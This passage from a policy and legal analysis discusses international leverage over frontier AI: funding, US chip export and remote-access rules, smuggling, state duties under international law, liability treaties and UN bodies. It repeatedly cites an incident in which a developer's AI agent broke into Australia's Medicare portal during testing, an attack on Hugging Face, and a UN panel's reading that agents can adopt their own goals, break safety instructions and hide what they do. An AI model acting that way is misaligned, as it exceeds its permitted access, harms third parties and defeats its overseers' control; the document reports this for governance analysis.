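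Chinese developers have less money. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The Chinese state plays a larger part through a national AI fund of about $8 billion and through local subsidies, so a foreign funder would have even less influence there.

Google and Meta can fund AI from their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic rely partly on outside investors. In February 2026, Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank together promised OpenAI $110 billion. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, also invest in AI developers. Singapore's GIC helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic the same month, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These states have a reason to worry about an AI disaster abroad, but if one of them insisted that a developer slow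 down, the developer could probably find another investor.

Investors often have little say in how AI companies are run. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the shareholder votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the largest shareholders in the world, has published expectations for how company boards should manage AI risks, but it does not automatically divest from companies that ignore them.

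No large investor is publicly known to have made its funding conditional on safety tests or a pause in training. Some have set conditions that pushed the other way. In 2025 SoftBank could have halved a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company by the end of the year. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged that conversion in court, did secure safety conditions. OpenAI agreed that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a model's release, and that its directors would consider only the company's mission on safety questions. The two officials had influence because OpenAI needed their cooperation and could not get it from anyone else.

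A government that buys AI can also use its money to weaken precautions. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

### Limits on investing in Chinese AI

The United States also restricts what its own investors may finance in China. Treasury rules in force since January 2025 forbid Americans to invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The limit is 10^24 FLOP for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The rules also ban investment in companies that develop models of any size for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, and they require investors to report many deals that involve smaller models. Congress wrote the programme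 into law in December 2025 and extended it to several other countries.

The lower limit for biological models suggests some concern about accidents or weapons, but a Chinese developer cannot get the ban lifted by being careful. The rules therefore give it no reason to test its models or let anyone inspect them. Chinese developers can also raise money elsewhere. When MiniMax, one such developer, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, Abu Dhabi's oldest sovereign wealth fund was among the main buyers. The rules also generally allow Americans to buy shares that already trade on a stock exchange.

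### Why chips are harder to replace

Funding for AI computing can come from any country, but few factories can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, which use ultraviolet light to print extremely fine patterns. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028.

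American export controls apply to these chips abroad through the foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the rule can cover a product made entirely outside the United States, with no American parts, if its makers used American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need US permission to sell a chip to a Chinese customer. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American chip, as nearly all of them do.

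This is a bold claim of jurisdiction, since neither the seller nor the sale has to be American. But the United States can enforce it by cutting companies that disobey off from American technology. TSMC needs American software and machines to keep working, so it can't ignore that threat the way Clearview AI, which needed nothing from Europe, could ignore European fines.

### The rule of November 2026

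The controls on chip sales left a gap because Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that such rentals would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia.

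On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or about two dozen other places, including Russia and Iran. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the supplier must presume that the licence requirement applies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

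According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), just 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, exceed the permitted amount. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, those chips would need more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations of the largest training runs. The rule therefore also applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt from this part if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Another exemption covers data centres whose Chinese customers use the chips only to recommend products or posts, as online shops and social networks do. Katten notes that the rule's preamble seems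 to limit this exemption to 90 days.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain, and an American court could strike down part of it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to tell companies that renting out computing power was not an export. The department had also asked Congress for a law giving it power over rentals, but Congress had not passed one. The rule does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents inside the United States, because those chips have never left the country.

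China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", Global Times reported in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling the dispute. China has similar leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that chipmakers and carmakers need. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them under a trade truce. The current truce expires on 10 January 2027.

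Malaysia has no frontier developer, but the rule affects it a great deal. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A finance minister nevertheless told Bloomberg, "We will comply". In The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, the bank CIMB estimates that the rule would reduce growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in the worst case. Within a few weeks, an American agency has thus changed how Malaysian companies operate in Malaysia, while Australia could not do the same to OpenAI in California.

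### Safety or advantage

The November rule applies to customers based on where their parent company is headquartered. A Chinese developer may need a licence to rent chips in Malaysia while an American developer needs none, regardless of how carefully either tests its models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to stop certain foreign actors from using American computing power against US national security and foreign policy interests. The rule also repealed a control on exporting the weights of the most powerful AI models, part of a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials had already declined to enforce.

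David Feith, a former national security official under Trump, defends controls by arguing that frontier AI rewards whoever has the most compute. His argument is about advantage, but a lead can help safety if the leader uses it for testing. Controls also mean that fewer companies can afford a frontier training run, so fewer can make a disastrous mistake. Records of where chips are could help inspectors verify a treaty. But the controls may make a treaty less likely. The November rule came as American and Chinese officials were preparing for their first AI safety dialogue, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute could affect the talks.

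American controls on chip sales to China would not have prevented the Medicare breach or the attack on Hugging Face, because they do not restrict OpenAI's chips. For an Australian worried about accidents in training, the controls slow Chinese developers but not the developers known to have caused trouble in Australia.

The US government could attach safety conditions to chip exports. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for selling some advanced chips to China, under terms set out in the Federal Register (2026). Sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, an outside laboratory must check every shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. None of these terms requires a buyer to test its AI models for dangerous behaviour. A Chinese developer short of chips might accept a licence that did, although the Chinese government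 would probably object to American inspectors.

### Smuggling and substitutes

Some restricted chips still reach China. Epoch AI found that trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, though nobody has counted the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier denied that chips were being diverted. Under oath on 1 December 2026, he acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, according to the congressman Gregory Meeks in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later he told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's restricted chips into China (Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*).

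The investigations centre on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia and that the United States blacklisted on 24 November. Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold it or what checks Nvidia had made, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The governments involved know little more about rentals. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of data centres' Chinese customers when the rule took effect, and that confidentiality agreements bind many operators. Nvidia has developed software to help detect diverted chips, but it earns money on every chip it sells, so officials have good reason to check its work.

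ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, mostly from domestic chips and rented foreign ones, with smaller amounts from legal purchases and smuggling. Chan puts the best Chinese models several months behind the American ones and attributes this to limited capital as well as export controls, so the lag does not measure the controls' effect. Chinese developers have also learned to use compute more efficiently. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though engineers have to spend time adapting their models to Chinese chips.

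Some people think the controls have helped China's chip industry by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that Chinese chip production sped up while the controls were in force and suggests that scarcity prompted many of the innovations that Chinese developers then published. The timing is little evidence that the controls caused the speed-up, because China was subsidising its chipmakers long before 2022. But if scarcity encourages developers to publish efficient models, it adds to the risk from published weights, because misusing those models takes fewer chips.

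Other countries also control parts of the supply chain. In principle, the Netherlands could refuse to service ASML's machines, or Taiwan could hold back TSMC's chips, until American developers accepted foreign safety inspectors. Either threat would be far more serious for OpenAI than an Australian fine. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and each country would harm its own most valuable company. The Dutch would also have trouble acting alone, because a subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for ASML's most advanced machines.

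## The duty of states not to harm one another

Most countries make no advanced chips, and few could resist American pressure for long, but they have a legal claim that does not depend on bargaining power. Under the no-harm rule of customary international law, a state must take reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from doing serious damage in other states. Only governments owe this duty, so a claim over the Medicare breach would be about how the United States regulated OpenAI.

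### A smelter, a minefield and a pulp mill

The rule goes back to a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about 11 kilometres north of the American border. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The farmers could not easily sue, because Canadian courts did not hear claims about damage to foreign land and American courts had no power over the smelter. A private company owned the smelter, but the two governments took over the dispute and agreed in 1935 to put it to three arbitrators. Canada paid $350,000 for the early damage, and the arbitrators awarded another $78,000 in 1938.

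In their final award, in 1941, the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The harm must be of "serious consequence", and the victim must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence". The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, treats this as the first recognition of the duty. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the arbitrators had a study they called probably the most thorough ever made of an area polluted by industrial smoke, whereas Australia's evidence about the Medicare breach depends largely on OpenAI's own records.

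In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because nobody could have mined such a closely watched channel without the Albanians noticing, and they had warned no one. Albania did not pay compensation until the 1990s. The court accepted circumstantial evidence of knowledge because a victim cannot investigate on another state's territory, but it refused to assume that a government knows everything that happens within its borders.

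In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The court declared that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but found that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution, and the one mill that had been built stayed open. The judges also said that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that could do significant harm across a border. A government would owe this assessment to neighbouring states, whereas Walter Wagner had asked an American court for a similar document about the collider.

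### The steps a careful government would take

The fullest account of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The UN General Assembly elects the commission's legal experts to write down and develop international law. The articles require the state where a hazardous activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that took proper care has not broken it even if an accident happens. The commission expects states to take the care expected of "a good Government", and it expects more care from rich states and for more hazardous activities.

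The government must first require its permission for the activity, even if the activity began before the government adopted the rules. It must base each decision on an assessment of possible harm in other countries. The operator can write the assessment, but the government must have someone evaluate it and is responsible for the conclusion. If the assessment finds a risk of significant harm, the government must send it to the states that might be harmed and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. Any of those states can then ask for consultations on how to reduce the risk.

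If the talks fail, the home state may still authorise the activity, as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. It may also withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, though it must share as much as it can. Much of what Australia would want to know about an American frontier model could fall under one of these exceptions.

A state that has received no warning can start the process itself if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it is at risk and explains them in writing. During the talks, it can ask the home state to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. OpenAI's admissions to the Australian parliament would give Australia those grounds. Australia could send such a request to the United States now, although it could not compel an answer.

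The procedure was designed for dams and chemical plants, and the commission assumed that most cases would involve only a few states, but a frontier model could affect nearly every state. If the United States had to notify every other government before each major training run and wait six months, the model might be out of date before all the replies arrived. One notification covering a developer's whole testing programme would be more practical. The International Court of Justice has similarly allowed states to assess the greenhouse gas emissions of many activities together.

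The General Assembly only "took note" of the articles, as their main drafter recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), and governments have never turned them into a binding treaty. They bind states only where they restate customary law. The basic duty of prevention is customary law, as is some form of assessment and consultation, but the six-month wait is probably the commission's own proposal.

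### What the climate opinion added

On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the UN General Assembly's request. Advisory opinions are not binding, but all 15 judges supported this one, and Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark advisory opinion on States' legal obligations* calls it an authoritative reading of the law.

The court confirmed that the duty covers damage to the global climate as well as pollution that crosses a particular border. It also settled whether a state breaches the main duty only once harm has occurred, as earlier cases had seemed to hold. Jutta Brunnée explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that a state can now break the duty by failing to act on a risk, even if no harm results. A claimant needs to prove damage only if it wants compensation.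 Any state may complain, even one that has suffered no special injury.

Private companies produce much of the pollution, and the court said that governments must regulate them and enforce the rules. A government can therefore break international law by regulating companies inadequately, according to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025). It also cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other states contribute to the same danger.

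A state also fails to show due diligence if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the science is uncertain. The precautionary principle, which Wagner could not persuade an American judge to apply, is therefore part of a duty that already binds the United States.

All of this was about the environment, however. *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* (Mayer, 2026) describes the duty the court identified as one to prevent significant harm to the climate system. According to a University of Auckland analysis, the court's "stringent" standard of due diligence is for climate change mitigation. The judges relied on decades of scientific reports that governments had accepted, whereas researchers have reached no such agreement about catastrophic AI risk.

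### Whether the duty covers frontier AI

The argument for extending the duty to AI has four premises: that frontier AI creates a risk of significant harm abroad, that the home state knows or should know about the risk, that the activity is under that state's jurisdiction, and that reasonable precautions exist. If all four are true and the home state does nothing, it has broken its duty.

Jurisdiction is the easiest to establish. Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for hazardous activity on its territory, whoever carries it out. The United States is therefore responsible for OpenAI's work in California. If a Chinese developer trained a model in a Malaysian data centre, Malaysia would have duties under the articles. China might share them, because the commission expects every state with jurisdiction over an activity to comply.

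Developers can take reasonable precautions against accidents in testing. OpenAI started monitoring its training runs in real time after the breach, which suggests it could have done so before. The United States itself helped to defeat one defence it might raise, that no federal law let it impose such monitoring. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used against Union shipping. Britain said it had done what its own law allowed. In 1872 arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million and criticised Britain for overlooking its obligation to amend inadequate laws.

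Precautions against loss of control are harder to specify, since nobody knows which would work. Halting frontier training would prevent the harm, but under the 2001 articles, states should weigh an activity's value against its danger. The commentary adds that prevention should not cost so much that the activity stops being economically viable. The duty is therefore a much better basis for demanding monitoring and containment than for demanding a ban.

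The test for knowledge is what a properly informed observer would have realised at the time. A government is not responsible for dangers that nobody could have foreseen, but it must keep up with technology and look for hazards. A claim therefore depends partly on when the breach happened. The agent entered the Medicare portal in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so Australia would have trouble showing that American officials should have expected an agent to break into a foreign government's website. Those officials would find it hard to argue that a similar breach now was unforeseeable.

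The articles count both a low probability of disaster and a high probability of lesser harm as significant risks. That definition seems to fit frontier AI well. AI researchers' survey estimates are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but they probably amount to "plausible indications", which are enough to oblige a government to investigate.

### Harm through physical consequences

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The commission added this limit to exclude the effects of monetary, economic and social policy, such as a rise in interest rates that ruins a neighbour's exporters. The activity itself must have a physical quality that leads to the damage. Smoke from a smelter clearly qualifies, but commands that an AI agent sends to a server may not.

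A supporter of the AI claim could reply that the commands are electrical signals and that the agent changed what was stored on a disk in Australia, but that reasoning would also cover a bank transfer, and the commission meant to exclude monetary harm. The reply is stronger if an agent shuts down a power station or disables hospital equipment, because people would then suffer physical injury. A judge might still say that the agent's computing had no physical quality.

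In the commission's own example, stockpiling weapons counts as hazardous because they may explode by accident, but not merely because somebody may later fire them. A model that escapes during a test is more like the accidental explosion. A terrorist using a published model to design a pathogen is more like somebody firing the weapons, so the articles would probably not make the model's home state responsible for preventing the attack.

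The articles' limit to physical effects may not apply under customary law. The rule in *Corfu Channel* protects other states' rights without mentioning physical effects, but it covers only what a state knowingly allows. The climate opinion requires less certainty about danger, but it concerns the environment. A claimant would have to combine the broad protection of *Corfu Channel* with the precaution of the climate opinion, which no international court has yet done.

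### The dispute over computer networks

Governments have already argued for years about whether a duty of due diligence applies to cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for internationally wrongful acts committed through computers. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since said that due diligence is binding online. Britain and Israel doubt that there is enough state practice to establish such a rule, and the United States has not endorsed one.

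Even supporters of this duty mostly have a modest version in mind. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, says that a state must act against an operation from its territory that seriously harms another state's rights. Most of the lawyers thought that the duty applied only if the state knew of the operation, and that the state did not have to monitor networks to prevent one. Even OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time, so a duty that begins when the government finds out would not have stopped it.

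Australia's own position could be used against it. In 2021 it said that a state aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it, if able. The break-in by OpenAI's agent was not by itself a wrongful act of any state, because the agent belonged to a private company. The agent had also finished before the US government could have known about the break-in.

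States arguably have a stronger duty to prevent cross-border harm from AI development than from ordinary hacking. Hackers hide from the government whose territory they use, and watching every network for them would be expensive and intrusive. Frontier AI developers are a few known companies with large buildings. A government can license and inspect them without reading everyone's messages, so it can reasonably do more to prevent accidents.

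### An Australian claim against the United States

Albanese warned of "legal consequences" after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. If his government brought a claim against the United States, it would have to show that the American government had failed to supervise a company whose tests endangered other countries, but not that the American government had ordered or controlled the agent.

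Australia's case is weakest on the damage. "Significant" harm need not be serious, but it must be more than detectable and have a real, measurable effect on something like health, industry or property. The Medicare breach probably fell short, since the agent apparently did not reach patient records. The portal's closure caused some loss, but Australia would struggle to show that a few days without medical spending statistics harmed public health.

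Australia could avoid that problem by complaining about the risk without seeking compensation. It could cite OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations as evidence of a pattern, and point out that no American law required the company to tell the US government about the breach, let alone the Australian government. Under the 2001 articles, governments should set up suitable monitoring. If Australia won, it could seek a declaration and, more valuable to it than compensation for repairing a website, an assurance that the United States would make developers contain their tests and report accidents.

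The United States would reply that the 2001 articles do not cover software, that it could not have foreseen the breach in June and that it has since obtained promises from the companies. It might add that Australia had left a flaw in its portal. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems missed the intrusion, Cyprus Mail reported. An injured state's own negligence can reduce its compensation, but it would not excuse a failure to regulate OpenAI.

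On the evidence so far, Australia would probably lose a claim for damages. Its claim about the continuing risk is stronger, particularly for breaches after the attack on Hugging Face, but would still need a court to extend the duty to software.

### Why there may be no court

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have agreed to let it. They can agree after the dispute arises, as Canada and the United States did for the Trail arbitration, or in advance through a treaty. A state can also make a standing declaration that accepts the court's authority over disputes with other states that have done the same. More than 70 states, including Australia, have such declarations in force.

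In 1985 the United States withdrew its declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, after the court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels and the mining of its harbours. Nicaragua won the following year, but the United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. China has no declaration either, because the People's Republic disowned the previous government's in 1972, and it usually opts out of treaty clauses that would send disputes to the court. The two main home states of frontier AI can therefore refuse a case about it, and either could veto enforcement if it agreed to a case and lost.

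Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, too, a dispute about the convention can go to the court or to arbitration only if the parties agree.

The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states it concerns. A majority of the General Assembly could ask the court what international law requires of states that host frontier AI developers, as the Assembly did with states' obligations on climate change. The court might decline to answer if the question were really about Australia's dispute with the United States, so the question would have to be general. An opinion could settle whether the duty covers software and give national courts something to cite. But if the judges held that the duty stopped at physical harm, it would be much less useful to governments that now invoke it in negotiations.

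### Human rights as another route

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate the most dangerous AI development. They base this obligation mainly on the precautionary principle together with the right to life, rather than on the rules for pollution. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and applies to any threat of human extinction. The right to life requires governments to protect people from foreseeable dangers as well as to refrain from killing them.

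The climate opinion supports part of this, but the court described a "precautionary approach or principle" that guides due diligence "where applicable", which is weaker than a separate obligation covering every technology that might kill everyone. The court also said that human rights law may require governments to regulate private companies.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life, but a state's duties under it cover people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. This limits the treaty's use against cross-border harm. The International Court of Justice has held that a state can owe duties abroad where it exercises jurisdiction, such as in occupied territory, but in 2025 it declined to say what other situations qualify. An Australian patient is not ordinarily under American jurisdiction, so the United States may owe that patient no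 duty under the treaty. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

The duty of states not to harm one another matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. AI that killed everyone would kill Americans too, so a duty to protect people in the United States would be enough to require precautions, which would also protect foreigners. But that domestic duty would not protect foreigners from an accident that disabled hospitals in Jakarta and spared the United States.

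### Paying for harm without proof of fault

Since due diligence depends on what a government should have done, a victim has to investigate another state's laws, knowledge and options. Victims don't have to do this under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, which requires a state that launches a space object to pay for any damage it causes on the ground, however careful the state was. A state whose territory or facility is used for a launch also counts as a launching state, even if the rocket is private. When debris from a SpaceX capsule landed on farmland in New South Wales in 2022, the United States would have owed compensation for any damage, even if SpaceX had made no mistake.

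The best-known claim concerned Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite that broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless, but it recovered only about a fifth of its costs, and only after three years of negotiation. The convention provides for a commission to hear claims, but its decision is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound.

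A similar treaty for AI would make it unnecessary to argue about what American officials knew in June 2026. It would also give home states a financial reason to supervise developers. Before the United States lets private launch companies fly, it makes them show that they can cover losses to third parties, usually with insurance. It could require the same of developers that give agents access to the internet.

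But space debris is easier to trace than a computer intrusion. Australia learned whose agent had entered its portal because OpenAI told it, and a government that had to pay for every reported breach might prefer not to hear about them. A treaty would therefore need penalties for concealment or an independent way of finding breaches. It would also have to define damage more broadly than the space convention, which covers death, injury and loss of property but does not clearly cover stolen data. Compensation would not help after a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or receive it.

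The International Law Commission's 2006 draft principles on compensation recommend that states make operators of hazardous activities liable without proof of fault and require them to carry insurance or other financial security. The principles have the same scope as the 2001 articles, so the doubt about physical consequences also applies to them.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that liability systems confined to national territory are increasingly inadequate for AI, and that research on responsible AI has neglected what happens after harm occurs. Tran outlines a global system of compensation and accountability, but acknowledges that it is in tension with an AI arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict liability for space during their own arms race, when each launched satellites that could fall on the other. American and Chinese AI agents can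 likewise break into the other country's systems, which gives both governments some reason to want a liability treaty for AI. But each would also have to accept claims from every other country, and most of those countries have no frontier developer and would never have to pay a claim themselves.

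## What international institutions can do, and who consents

A liability treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the two states whose developers cause most of the risk could stay out. Most forms of international control over frontier AI have this problem, but some need much less agreement than others. "A global AI agency" may mean anything from a committee that writes reports to an inspectorate with access to data centres. The table separates five jobs such a body could do, starting with the least demanding.

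| Function | What a state gives up | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Almost nothing | A UN majority, or any group of willing states |
| Setting standards | Nothing if they are voluntary, some freedom to legislate if they are binding | Each state that adopts them |
| Sharing incident reports | Secrecy about failures and security flaws | The states where developers work, or the developers themselves |
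| Certifying or inspecting | The last word on whether its own supervision is good enough | The developers' home states, unless trading partners can put enough pressure on them |
| Developing AI jointly | Money, control over research and, in some plans, the right to have frontier developers of its own | The founding members, or every capable state if the laboratory is to have a monopoly |

### Assessing the evidence

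In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. When the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel could start work over American objections because it has no power over anyone. Its mandate covers only civilian AI, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

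The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, according to the report's web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. By the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. According to panel figures quoted in the Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, 75 percent of the computing capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States, 15 percent is in China and 10 percent is everywhere else. The panel also called the institutions that should provide independent risk assessments "embryonic".

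Many governments can't evaluate the most advanced models themselves, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The UN panel can help them understand published research, but it has no right to see developers' records. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reported that existing safety tools often rely on the limited test data that companies choose to disclose. The panel's own work also relies on such data.

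The panel's first short brief covered the attack on Hugging Face and came out on 21 September, about two months after the event. That is quick for a UN body, though METR had already published its investigation. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) summarises two readings of the attack. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried about the other, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had come together that summer (Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026)).

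The panel added that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure can spread across borders. At the UN, collective security is mainly the responsibility of the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

Bengio also chairs the older International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in England in 2023. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. It focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers jobs, culture and development. About 30 countries have backed the safety report, and the UN panel reports to all 193 UN members. The overlap wastes some effort, but it also means no single government can end the work by withdrawing. The United States supported the first edition of the safety report but not the second, which was still published.

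### Common tests and a European treaty

A network of government AI institutes, formed in November 2024, has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. The members removed "safety" from its name in late 2025. The network's technicians run the same tests on the same models to check whether they get the same results. Without that work, a standard that required a model to pass a test would mean something different in each country. The network cannot make a developer hand over a model, and China isn't a member.

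The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone further and written a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, including to countries outside Europe. It requires parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

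For frontier AI, the convention's exceptions matter more than its duties. Governments may exempt national security activities, and each can choose how to apply the principles to private companies. The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Australia could argue that an uncontrolled agent in a health insurance portal met that condition. But the United States signed the convention under President Biden and has not ratified it, so the convention does not require it to regulate OpenAI.

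### Reporting accidents without blame

Airlines, pilots and manufacturers report their own mistakes far more readily than AI developers do, and the newsletter Regroup Playbook recommends copying the system that makes this possible. It comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago. Under its rules, accident investigators look for causes and do not assign blame or liability. People who report an honest error or a near miss generally need not fear that it will be used against them, though regulators still punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

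These rules also determine who investigates. The state where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the states where the airline is based and where the manufacturer designed and built the aircraft can take part. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare breach, Australian investigators would have led the inquiry and Americans could have taken part. The Australians would also have had a right to information held in the United States. Instead, Australia got that information from an email and a voluntary witness.

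Blame-free reporting is hard to combine with the "failure to prevent" offence that Australian reviewers have suggested. If OpenAI faces prosecution for whatever it discloses, its lawyers will tell it to disclose less. Aviation partly avoids this by separating safety investigators from prosecutors. For AI, a legislature could protect a company that reports an incident within, say, 72 hours, and punish one that conceals it. That would reward prompt reporting without excusing a developer that had taken no precautions, though it would still depend on someone noticing the incident.

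### Common rules with national enforcement

The Chicago conference nearly failed. The United States, which led in aircraft production, wanted freedom for its airlines, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and set fares. Regroup Playbook recounts that the delegates left most of these commercial questions to later deals between pairs of countries and agreed on technical matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. ICAO's standards now fill 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, but national regulators write them into law and enforce them.

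ICAO's governing council can adopt a new standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of member states objects, so states don't have to ratify a new treaty. A state that cannot comply must disclose this, so the others know which of its rules fall short.

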